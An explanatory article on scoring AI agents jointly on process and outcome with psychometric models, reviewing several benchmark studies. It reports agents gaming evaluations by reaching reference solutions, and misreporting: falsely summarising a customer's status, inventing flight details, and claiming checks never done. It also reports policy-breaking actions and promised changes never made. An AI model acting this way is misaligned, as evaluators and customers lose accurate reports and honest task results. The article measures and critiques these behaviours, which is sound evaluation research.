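# Scoring AI agents jointly on process and outcome with psychometric diagnostic models

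## What does it mean to score both an agent's process and its outcome?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to work towards a goal. Most agents combine a language model with software that lets it search records, run code or issue payments. Researchers test agents on collections of tasks called benchmarks and usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent reached the right result. Psychometrics, the statistical study of measurement by tests, offers another way to interpret these results. Its models treat each answer as evidence about an ability that nobody can observe directly. Two families of these models, item response theory (IRT) and cognitive diagnostic models (CDMs), come from educational testing. Either could in principle use two scores for each task, one for how the agent worked and one for the result it reached.

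### One refund, marked twice

*LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that keep a structured record of what they have looked up, reproduces a retail case from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. A customer named Chen Silva wants to return a tablet that cost $989.70 and asks for the refund to go to a credit card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and Silva had paid with a gift card. The agent retrieves Silva's profile and all four orders, including the payment record, and identifies the right tablet and price. It then offers to send the refund to Silva's Mastercard, which the policy doesn't allow.

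An outcome mark records whether the chosen action or the final result is correct. A refund to the Mastercard would earn a 0. (In the paper's own system, a separate policy check intercepts forbidden changes and returns the reason to the model.) A process mark records whether the reasoning, the reading of the facts or the procedure behind the action meets a stated standard. The right process mark for this refund is less obvious. The agent fetched the correct record, but we can't tell from the transcript whether it overlooked the payment method, misunderstood the rule, or got both right and gave in to the customer.

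An evaluator could learn more by separately asking the agent how Silva paid and where the policy allows refunds to go. Suppose the process mark is 1 only if both answers are right. Combining this mark with the outcome mark gives four possible results. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) combined marks this way for 19,663 agent decisions and listed the conclusions that each result does not support. The last column below follows their list; the refund examples are invented.

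| Process | Outcome | How it could happen in the refund task | What the two marks do not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent answers both questions correctly and refunds the gift card | That the agent understood everything relevant |
| Right | Wrong | The agent answers both questions correctly and refunds the Mastercard | That the fault lies purely in choosing the action |
| Wrong | Right | The agent answers that the policy sends every refund to a gift card, and refunds the gift card | That the agent used a shortcut, or that the wrong answer mattered |
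| Wrong | Wrong | The agent answers that Silva paid by Mastercard, and refunds the Mastercard | That the wrong answer caused the wrong refund |

When an agent answers questions about a situation correctly but then acts wrongly, its decision seems to be at fault. That diagnosis holds only if the questions covered what the decision required. Suppose the evaluator had asked only which tablet Silva meant and what it cost. Another customer might return the same tablet at the same price, but have paid by Mastercard and have no gift card on file. The correct answers would be the same for both customers but the correct refunds would differ, so an agent could answer every question correctly and still lack the fact that determines the refund. Li and colleagues offer a way to check for this problem without running an agent. The evaluator groups all the situations that share the same correct answers,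 then checks whether each group has an action that is acceptable in all its situations. If any group has no such action, the questions cannot support the diagnosis. The evaluator can check every situation in a small simulated world, but failing to find a counterexample in records of real conversations proves little. Even if the questions pass the check, that does not show that the agent used those facts when it acted.

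A pass rate counts the case in the third row of the table as a plain success. This case is often called "lucky-correct", though the success may not be due to chance. An agent that believes all refunds go to gift cards will handle Silva's return correctly every time. It will also fail every time with the customer who paid by Mastercard and has no gift card. But if the wrong answer concerns a fact that the decision didn't need, the mark is little help in predicting how the agent will do elsewhere.

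### What the outcome mark covers

The outcome mark also has to be defined, and the definition determines which of the four results an evaluator sees. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, gives a reward of 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database and the agent's replies contain all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which has an airline task converted from *τ²-Bench*, uses essentially the same scheme. A language model also judges whether the agent complied with the airline's policy, and the benchmark records this verdict but gives it zero weight in the task score.

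Checks of this sort can credit an agent that has done no work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, and it passed 38% of them. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that never replies leaves the database in the same state as one that properly refuses. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, which means that a positive result from the check indicates success at the task, from task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. The impossible requests lack task validity, because the empty agent passes them without any knowledge of ticket rules.

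*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. A customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up her profile, which lists her as "regular", but then transfers her to a human colleague with a written summary that calls her a Gold member. It still earns the full reward of 1.0, because the check covers only whether it looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. Cao and colleagues call such results "corrupt success" and count this one as a failure to report data faithfully. One could equally call the false summary part of the outcome, since a human colleague would probably act on it. The line between process and outcome depends partly on what the benchmark's designers chose to check.

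Outcome marks also err in the other direction. When Li and colleagues replayed the decisions marked wrong in three simulated environments, 5% to 42% of them were optimal, depending on the system and the environment. The list of acceptable actions had been too strict, so some decisions in the "right reading, wrong action" cell belong in the "both right" cell.

### Three things called process

Evaluators use the word "process" for three kinds of evidence, and an agent can pass on one while failing on another.

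The most direct evidence of an agent's process is its written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. If an agent wrote "the customer asked for the Mastercard, so the policy must allow it", an evaluator could mark the inference wrong whatever happened next. But the text may not reflect the computation that produced the action, and Li and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues in support of this point. Some models also write no reasoning. Most of the systems that Li and colleagues studied are "System One" models, which score a supplied list of options in a single pass and return probabilities without generating text.

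Observable steps are the second kind. They include which records the agent opened, in what order, what it told the user and what it changed. These steps are recorded in the trajectory, the sequence of an agent's actions, observations and written reasoning in one attempt at a task. To score the process, someone has to compare the steps with a standard. Cao and colleagues compare what the agent read with what it told the user, what the policy says with what the agent did, and what the agent claimed to have done with what it actually did. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* contain such standards. For example, an agent must confirm the facts before it offers compensation, and must not offer any unless the user asks.

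*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a refund case where such a standard would catch the error early. The customer wants each of two orders refunded to the other order's payment method, but will accept the original methods if the shop does not allow this. The agent commits to the first preference before determining what the policy permits, and so loses the fallback the customer had offered.

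A standard for steps can also be too narrow. *AgentLens* (2026) sorts coding runs that passed their tests into three tiers, "ideal", "solid" and "lucky". Some agents took an unconventional but coherent route that did not closely resemble the reference solutions. A score based on resemblance alone would have marked them down, but the combined score also counts coherence and places them in the solid tier. Auditing behaviour also cannot reveal faulty reasoning that happens to produce correct steps, a limit Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. They suggest logging the written reasoning, which brings back the doubt about whether that text is faithful.

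The third kind consists of answers to probes. A probe is a separate factual question about the situation in which the agent must act, like the two questions about Silva's refund. Li and colleagues ask, for example, whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding and whether the rules permit a given action. The correct answers come from the simulator, the database or the labels in the data, so nobody has to interpret a chain of reasoning. The model answers each question in isolation, without seeing the other questions or its own earlier answers, so that answering doesn't change the decision. As a result, a probe measures whether the model can read a fact when asked, but doesn't show whether it used that fact when choosing an action.

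In Silva's case the three kinds of evidence could easily disagree. The agent passes a check that it opened the order record but fails a check that its offer complied with policy. Its answers to probes might both be right, and its written reasoning might not mention the payment method. A process mark therefore means little unless the evaluator says which kind of evidence it rests on.

### From marks to ability

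Scores describe what happened on particular tasks, but people who use evaluations mostly want to know how the agent will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that a person can get different scores on two tests taken at the same time, and that neither score is the ability itself.

The most common way to estimate an agent's ability from its scores is to average them, which treats every item (a scored question or task) alike. Suppose agent A passes six of ten easy tasks and agent B passes six of ten hard ones. Both average 60%, though few people would call them equally able.

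IRT deals with this by giving each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. Ability here is a continuous quantity that the analyst infers from the marks. Wang and colleagues trace the approach's popularity to work that Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch began in the 1950s and 1960s. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct mark as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

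The probability that an agent passes an item depends only on the difference between the agent's ability and the item's difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is a convention. An agent of ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. Its probability of passing is 0.5 on an item of difficulty 1 and 0.27 on an item of difficulty 2.

Suppose the easy tasks above have difficulty −1 and the hard ones have difficulty 1. A pass rate of 60% means that ability exceeds difficulty by about 0.4, which puts agent A at −0.6 and agent B at 1.4. On a new task of difficulty 0, the model predicts that A passes 36% of the time and B 80%. These predictions are rough because each ability estimate uses only ten tasks and has a standard error of about 0.65. We assumed the difficulties here, but psychometricians normally estimate them from the answers of many test-takers.

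A single number for ability suits a test that requires only one skill. Silva's refund requires several: finding the payment record, applying the refund rule, and carrying out the permitted refund when the customer has asked for a different one. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which applies psychometric methods to language models, criticizes standard IRT for reducing multiple skills to a single number, and notes that multidimensional versions use a list of abilities instead.

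CDMs instead infer a profile of discrete skills, each of which the test-taker has either mastered or not. *Statistical Applications to Cognitive Diagnostic Testing* (Zhang, Liu and Ying, 2023) describes how experts first state which skills each item requires. The model then estimates the profile that best explains the pattern of right and wrong answers, allowing for guesses (correct answers without the required skills) and slips (wrong answers despite having them). For a customer-service agent, the profile might show that it finds records and applies rules but does not hold to them under pressure. A developer would learn more about what to repair from this profile than from an ability score of 0.4.

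Researchers have begun to fit cognitive diagnosis models (CDMs) to language models' responses. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a table with a single entry for each model and item, 1 if the response was correct and 0 otherwise, which leaves no room for a separate score for the process.

### When is a joint score more than a sum?

When each task gets one mark for process and one for outcome, adding up the marks or reporting the two totals side by side hides how the marks were paired on each task. For example, two agents might each attempt 100 tasks. The first gets both process and outcome right on 70 and both wrong on 30. The second gets both right on 40, only the process right on 30, and only the outcome right on the other 30. Both agents have 70 correct process marks and 70 correct outcome marks, but the second got 30 of its 70 correct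 outcomes on tasks where its process was wrong, and the first got none that way.

Multiplying the marks within each task separates the two agents, with scores of 70 and 40. Cao and colleagues do this with a gate that sets a success to zero if the agent violates any of six standards. The rule is sensible for deciding which completed tasks a business should accept, although they concede that it treats trivial and serious violations alike. But it discards a lot of information about ability, because an agent that understood the refund rule and made a mistake at the last step gets the same zero as one that understood nothing.

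Entering the two marks into the Rasch model as two items does not help either. For a given agent, the probability of "process right, outcome wrong" divided by the probability of "process wrong, outcome right" is exp(outcome difficulty − process difficulty), which does not depend on ability. Under this model, then, which of the two marks was correct carries no information about ability once the total is known. The ability estimate depends only on the number of correct marks, so it is equivalent to adding the marks and putting the sum on a different scale.

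A joint score is more informative than a sum only when the combination of marks changes what one infers about the agent. An IRT model with partial credit can use the combination if someone first ranks the possible combinations, as some school tests do when they mark an answer and the reason for it separately. A CDM can use it by tracing the two marks to different skills. Some agent benchmarks already report scores that such models could use. In *TimeSage-MT*, a benchmark of data analysis over several turns of conversation, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) publish scores for nine capabilities beside the overall outcome score. They point out that an agent may link its methods correctly and still have misread the data, which the overall score cannot show. However, the capability scores are descriptive, and no statistical model connects them to the outcomes. As of December 2026, no published study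 appears to have fitted a full diagnostic model to agents' process and outcome marks together. Such a model would have to predict results on new tasks better than the two totals do, and this has not been tested.

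## How often do process and outcome come apart in AI agents?

The quality of an agent's process often doesn't match the quality of its outcome, but the rate depends on what an evaluator counts as a bad process. Researchers have found faulty processes in between 0% and 83% of the runs that benchmarks mark as successful. Most of them start with successful runs and examine how the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues instead mark both process and outcome for every decision, so they can also measure how often a model reads a situation correctly and then acts wrongly.

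### Passing the tests by a poor route

A programming agent can fix a bug by finding the cause, changing the code and testing the change, or by trial and error until the tests pass. *AgentLens* estimates how common trial-and-error successes are, using 2,614 runs by eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. The 60 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real open-source software. Enough runs passed on 47 of them to build a reference graph, which merges several passing runs on the same task and always excludes the run being evaluated.

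A program labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, and compares the run with the reference. It then computes a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages present + 0.12 × stage order + 0.10 × structural match + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of reference steps that the run matches. Coherence falls when the agent goes back to an earlier stage or blindly repeats an action. The next two terms compare the run's mix and order of stages with those of the reference. Structural match measures whether the run takes the same steps in roughly the same order. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

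A passing run counts as lucky if it scores below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 had 1 lucky pass out of 196 (0.5%), while GPT-4.1 had 26 out of 112 (23.2%).

In 42 of these 122 runs, the agent retried until something worked, and in 41 it made a partial fix whose gaps the tests did not catch. In 19 it made a quick fix and stopped without testing it. In five, all by GPT-4.1, the agent explored at great length. One of these runs used 100 steps and 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix, and the last 57 steps were exploration after the tests had passed. In the remaining 15, the agent reached a valid fix by a different route from the reference runs. Excluding these 15 lowers the overall rate to 9.4%.

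On one bug in Requests, a Python library, five passing runs scored between 22 and 88. In the highest-scoring run, GPT-4o found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33 for a four-step run in which it made its edit and checked nothing. *AgentLens* describes two other passing runs, by GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4.1, as never editing the source code. If that is right, neither agent fixed the bug, and either the tests missed it or the results were recorded incorrectly.

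The cutoff of 47 comes from a different score that the paper also defines, with other components and weights. The researchers chose those weights by searching, on 278 pilot runs, for the combination that best separated passing runs from failing ones. The best threshold on that score was 46.4. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the score above, which already gives every passing run 10 points for having passed. A passing run is therefore lucky if the rest of its score is less than 37 out of 90.

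A cutoff set this way selects the passing runs that most resemble failures. There will always be some, because the scores of passing and failing runs overlap. The score tuned on the pilot runs is higher for a randomly chosen passing run than for a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. Nobody set the cutoff by reading runs and judging which processes were bad. Five software engineers and two language models checked the labels for individual steps, and the program's labels matched their consensus 94% of the time, but the paper reports no such check of the "lucky" label.

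The paper's signs of bad process also fit the label poorly. Its "regression loops" appear in 18% of lucky passes and 48% of top-tier passes, partly because the top runs are longer and more thorough. Blind retries are about equally common in both, though they waste more steps each time in lucky passes (11.4 against 2.7). The program flags missing verification in 94% of lucky passes, but only 57 of the 122 contain no verification step. A low score seems to reflect a lack of overlap with the usual solutions at least as much as chaotic work.

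The comparison between models is more robust than the overall rate. Rebuilding the references from a different selection of runs lowered the rate to 8.3%. The ranking of models by process score stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models, at 35%, but the third-best process score on the tasks it passed.

### Breaking the rules on the way to a success

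In customer service, the company's written policy provides a standard that doesn't depend on how other agents behaved. Cao and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 then judged every transcript against the six standards of their gate. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it accurately, be truthful about data and about its own actions, respect the customer's stated preferences, and address every direct question. The table shows the share of attempts that passed the benchmark's own check and the share that also met all six standards.

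| Model | Retail, benchmark's check | Retail, all standards met | Airline, benchmark's check | Airline, all standards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

GPT-5 broke at least one standard in about 27% of its successful attempts, while Mistral did so in 76% of its successes in retail and 78% in airline. Requiring compliance changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral fell from second place to third, but not in airline. It also cut reliability sharply. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but with full compliance on only 24%.

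The models broke different rules. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy forbids. It also sometimes promised to make a change after the customer had confirmed it, but never did. Mistral most often misreported data, for example by giving wrong refund totals or inventing flight details. A few successes were closer to pure accident, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent had no chance to act, but the benchmark still counted a success.

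The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and agreed with it on 94% to 95% of them. The false alarms included differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". Because the researchers checked only flagged cases, we don't know how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts along with those of the two other models.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports the highest rate in this literature. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. Of 58 conversations that earned a perfect reward on *τ²-Bench*, 48 (83%) broke at least one of these rules.

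All 58 come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 conversations, successful or not. The rule accounts for 449 of Claude's 723 violations, and the paper does not give the rate without it. Breaking it may not affect the customer at all, but some of the rarer violations could. Claude did arithmetic without a calculator 11 times when the rules required one, and 30 times it failed to check that a change had gone through. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke the message rule, but it changed accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity. Many businesses would disagree with a ranking that treated o4-mini as the safer agent on these two rules because it had fewer violations.

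One of the flagged successes shows how minor the faults can be. A customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates, and the agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100, partly because the agent said the new itinerary "makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. It also deducted points because the agent didn't look up the reservations again after the cancellation, a step from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task.

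Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 of the flagged violations and found no false positives, so the violations are probably real. But the 83% rate comes from one older model and counts any broken rule, however small.

### Passing without earning it

An agent can also pass by getting around the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by Scale AI of 3,810 passing trajectories on five benchmarks. Language models gave each trajectory one of three labels. A pass is "legitimate", the default label, if the solution reflects the ability the task is meant to test, and "unearned" if it does not. It is an "unearned violation" if there is also direct evidence of a concrete way of bypassing or deceiving the evaluation, an intention to use it, and a connection with the grade. A second model then challenged each label, and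 another model settled the disagreements.

The plain "unearned" label covers cases where the checker was too weak and there is no evidence that the agent exploited it on purpose. In one case, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. In another, it claimed to have verified facts that did not appear on the page it had fetched. The violations mostly involved access to a reference solution that the task should not have exposed.

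The largest changes between model generations were on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. On the tasks that Luo and colleagues used to compare models from the same company, the share of passed tasks that had a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the counts for all the tasks each model attempted, and its last column subtracts both kinds of unearned pass.

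| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Passed with a violation | Otherwise unearned | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 had fewer passes than Fable 5 (36 against 52) but more than twice as many legitimate passes. The ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reverses when only legitimate passes are counted. These counts don't measure what the models could have done, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the others had one, so it had more chances to pass and to commit a violation.

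Changes in which tasks are compared explain only a small part of the fall in violations among the newest models. A model that stops taking a shortcut may fail the task, which then drops out of the count of passes. To check for this effect, the researchers looked only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them (67%) and Fable 5.1 on four. A change in the test set-up could explain more of the drop. The researchers did not equalize the agents' access to the network or to each project's history, so they do not attribute the drop to better alignment.

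Violations were also concentrated in one benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196 passed tasks with a violation, but only 458 of the 3,391 passed tasks in the audit. The rate across the other four benchmarks was 2%. Luo and colleagues cite a similar contrast from the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the opportunities for violations that the benchmark offers.

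The audit also tracked three tasks before and after repair. In one, three models had each passed by retrieving a description they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers blocked network access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

To test the labels, two of the researchers independently marked 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them, or 87.2%. But kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.25, because one label was far more common than the other and two people would often agree by chance. All the disagreements went the same way, with one annotator harsher than the other. Given this and the kappa, both annotators must have chosen the common label for 33 trajectories and the rare label for one, so the sample barely tests whether people can agree on the rare label.

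With all three labels, the human annotators agreed on 31 trajectories and kappa was 0.54. The automated judges matched them on all 31, but this comparison excludes the eight trajectories the annotators disagreed on.

### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

The opposite mismatch, a sound process followed by a wrong result, appears in whole coding runs. *AgentLens* also scored the 679 runs that failed their tests. In 55% of them, the agent scored at least 40, which means it stayed fairly close to a known good process but went wrong somewhere along the way.

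Li and colleagues examine this mismatch in single decisions. Nearly half of their 19,663 situations come from a simulated household, and most of the rest come from customer service, a simple grid world and a text-based cooking game. They tested 17 fast systems that write no reasoning and one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1. The table shows results for six of the 18. "Right reading" means the system answered every probe about that situation correctly.

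| System | Both right | Right reading, wrong action | Wrong reading, right action | Both wrong | Wrong actions that follow a right reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 (reasoning) | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 81% |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 4.6% | 78% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Torchcast-27B | 60.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 79% |
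| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 49% |

For the five most accurate fast systems, between 73% and 81% of wrong actions followed a correct reading of the situation, and for GPT-6.1, 85% did. Misreading still makes an error much more likely. GPT-6.1 acted wrongly in 29.9% of the situations it misread, compared with 10.5% of those it read correctly. It read 94% of the situations correctly, so if its errors had nothing to do with reading, 94% of them would have followed a correct reading, rather than 85%. Misreading accounts for few errors in strong systems because they seldom misread.

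This also helps explain why the share tends to be higher in more accurate systems. When a system misreads less often, a larger share of its remaining errors must come after a correct reading, whatever causes them.

Two smaller comparisons show more directly that process and outcome marks measure different things, because in each one the two systems tied on one kind of mark and differed on the other. In one set of 600 situations from the cooking game, JEV and Gemma both answered every probe correctly, but JEV chose the right action 95% of the time and Gemma 73%. In 300 coding situations, both chose the right action every time, but JEV answered only 85% of the probes correctly and Gemma 97%.

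An experiment with customer records makes it less likely, in at least one setting, that the probes missed something needed for the decision. The researchers changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma and two other systems answered every probe about the changed records correctly, including those about the policy, but they switched actions in only 22% to 57% of the cases where they should have.

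Different systems also tend to make these errors in the same situations. Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time, which Li and colleagues count as competent. In 141 situations, all 14 read the situation correctly and then acted wrongly. If each system's errors of this kind had fallen at random among comparable situations, there would have been no situation in which all 14 made one. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141, compared with 88% overall. Some situations are evidently much harder to act on than to read, and a statistical model could represent this by giving the action and the reading separate difficulties.

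When every system fails at the same point, though, the answer key may also be at fault. In replays of the three simulated worlds, many of the answers marked as GPT-6.1's errors after a correct reading were as good as the listed ones. This was true of 34% in the household, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. The answer key was too strict, which inflated the 85% figure for GPT-6.1. As systems improve, a larger share of their apparent errors will be good answers that the key rejects, unless the key improves too.

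Customer service has a subtler version of the same problem. GPT-6.1 was the least accurate of the six strongest systems in that domain, at 71%. When the right action was to make a change, often one that the customer had just confirmed, it replied to the customer instead in 17% of cases and looked something up again in another 5%. These two errors account for 80% of its mistakes in customer service. The answer key comes from successful conversations in which the agent went ahead, so extra caution counts as a mistake, although a business might not see it that way.

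Most of the fast systems' wrong actions added at most one extra step (86% to 90% in the household and 77% to 84% in the cooking game). Errors after a misreading tended to do more damage. In the cooking game, 20% of them made the goal unreachable, compared with 6% of errors after a correct reading. An evaluator could therefore use the process mark to learn something about how much harm an agent's errors do, even when the outcome mark is already a failure.

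### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging these results into one rate of lucky success would be a mistake, as the table shows. For Li and colleagues, the last column gives the share of right actions that followed a wrong reading, for systems that were right more than half the time.

| Study | Fault | Unit | Share of right results with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens* | Wasteful, unverified or unusual route | Coding run | 0.5% to 23%, by model |
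| Cao and colleagues | Breach of any of six standards | Conversation | 27% to 78%, by model and domain |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breach of any rule in the instructions or generated plan | Conversation | 83%, one model |
| Luo and colleagues | Credit that the agent did not earn | Task with at least one pass | 0% to 73%, by model and benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | At least one misread fact | Single decision | 4.5% to 34%, by system |

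The faults are different, and a run can have one without the others. A programmer who wanders through a codebase for an hour before fixing a bug has wasted time but hasn't broken a rule or cheated. An agent that finds the reference solution may finish in a few tidy steps. A polite and efficient customer-service agent may quote a rule that doesn't exist. An agent could also have none of these faults and still reach its answer by an unsound inference. Luo and colleagues likewise say that their measure and the one in *AgentLens* are not equivalent, although a pass that comes from an incomplete fix could count as faulty under both.

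How often an agent meets every standard depends on the number of standards as well as their content. An agent that meets each of six standards 95% of the time, independently, will meet all six in 0.95⁶, or 74%, of its runs. AgentPex extracted 104 rules for Sophia's airline in its two main categories. An agent that obeys each of those rules 99% of the time, again independently, will complete only 0.99¹⁰⁴, or 35%, of its runs without a violation. A more careful agent can therefore look worse because it has more rules to follow. Real violations are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations.

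The studies also use different units. A conversation contains many decisions, any of which can go wrong, while Li and colleagues' figures concern one decision at a time. The audit by Luo and colleagues counts a task as violated if any passing attempt at it contained a violation, so a model with more attempts has more chances to have a task counted as violated.

A joint model has to estimate how the process and outcome marks are related, which requires process marks for failures as well as successes. Luo and colleagues audited only passes, so their data can't be used to estimate how much a violation raises the chance of passing. Where researchers marked the process in both successes and failures, process and outcome were related, but only loosely. AgentPex's score for following the rules on what an agent may say averaged 70 in conversations that succeeded and 57 in those that failed. A randomly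 chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

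## Can partial credit combine the two marks into one score?

Process and outcome marks are related but often disagree, so combining them into a single score for each task means deciding how much credit to give when only the process or only the outcome is right. Several agent benchmarks use a simple rule for this. Psychometrics offers partial-credit models, which estimate ability from items marked in ordered steps such as 0, 1 and 2. Most of these models still require someone to decide which kind of half-right result is better.

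### Requiring, averaging and counting

The strictest rule gives credit only when everything is right. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested 15 models on 24 invented tasks from daily life, office work and programming. They give each run up to three marks of 0 or 1. G records whether the agent reached the goal, P whether it respected the rules on how to get there, and E whether the evidence it had seen supports what it reported. The joint score is the product:

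J = G × P × E

A single 0 makes the whole score 0. In a code-repair task, an agent that fixes the bug but never runs the tests on its final version gets J = 0. An agent that fixes and tests the code after trying to write to a protected file also gets 0. In a document-revision task, an agent that follows the rules and logs its changes accurately but leaves one wrong figure in the text gets 0 too.

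Because J cannot distinguish these cases, Zhu, Wang and colleagues report it beside its components and use G alone as their main result. They also split the gap between the two:

G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E)

The first term counts runs that reached the goal but broke a rule. The second counts runs that reached it within the rules but without enough evidence. Suppose an agent reaches the goal on 20 of the 24 tasks, breaks a rule on 3 of those 20 and lacks enough evidence on 2 of the other 17. Its joint score is 15 out of 24, and the gap of 5 between 20 and 15 consists of the 3 runs that broke a rule and the 2 that lacked enough evidence.

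A product needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the standards that go into it. Cao and colleagues' gate of six standards removed more than a quarter of GPT-5's successes. *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gated score, which counts a success only if no forbidden change took effect. This score stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the plain success rate in every condition tested. This small difference isn't strong evidence of good behaviour, because the two scores can differ on only 2 of the benchmark's 16 groups of tasks.

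An average is more forgiving, because a good mark for one thing can make up for a bad mark for another. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) uses this formula to choose the best of several solutions to a problem:

score = α × outcome + (1 − α) × process

The paper sets α to 0.5 "to avoid overfitting to either approach". A researcher choosing among solutions can test this value against others by comparing how often each leads to a correct choice. That test isn't possible when the aim is to measure ability, because nobody knows an agent's true ability.

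The weights given to process and outcome can change which agent scores higher. In Li and colleagues' study, JEV read 83.3% of situations correctly and acted correctly in 76.4%, while Torchcast-27B read 85.7% correctly and acted correctly in 67.7%. With equal weights, JEV leads by 79.9 to 76.7. Torchcast leads if the outcome mark, for acting correctly, gets less than about 22% of the weight.

A third approach is to split the task into small requirements and count how many the agent met. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) does this for 87 tool-use tasks. A language model writes a checklist of 4 to 15 items for each task, based on the instructions and the official test. A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". The score is the share of "yes" marks among the items not marked "abstain". In one task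 from another benchmark, the agent had to publish a software package on a server. A failed run scored 4 out of 6, or 0.67, because it got the package's name, version, import and function right but didn't build the distributable file or start the server.

Most of these items describe what the agent should produce, so the score measures progress more than the quality of the process. It can still show differences between runs that a pass rate can't. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of runs, one with written instructions for the procedure and one without. In the 879 pairs where both runs failed, the instructions raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of pairs and lowered it by more than that in 18.7%.

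A second version of the score adds the official outcome to the checklist as one more item. A run that meets all nine items on its checklist but fails the official test scores 9/10, or 0.90. On a programming task with three items, a run that met all three but failed the official tests scored 3/4, or 0.75. The outcome has 10% of the weight on the first task and 25% on the second, only because the first checklist is longer.

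When a run passes the official test, the scoring program also changes every item the test covers (about 82% of all items) to yes, whatever the second model found in the log. This makes sense for items about the final product, which the test has checked directly. But in a joint score of process and outcome, it would erase most of the evidence that a correct result followed a faulty process.

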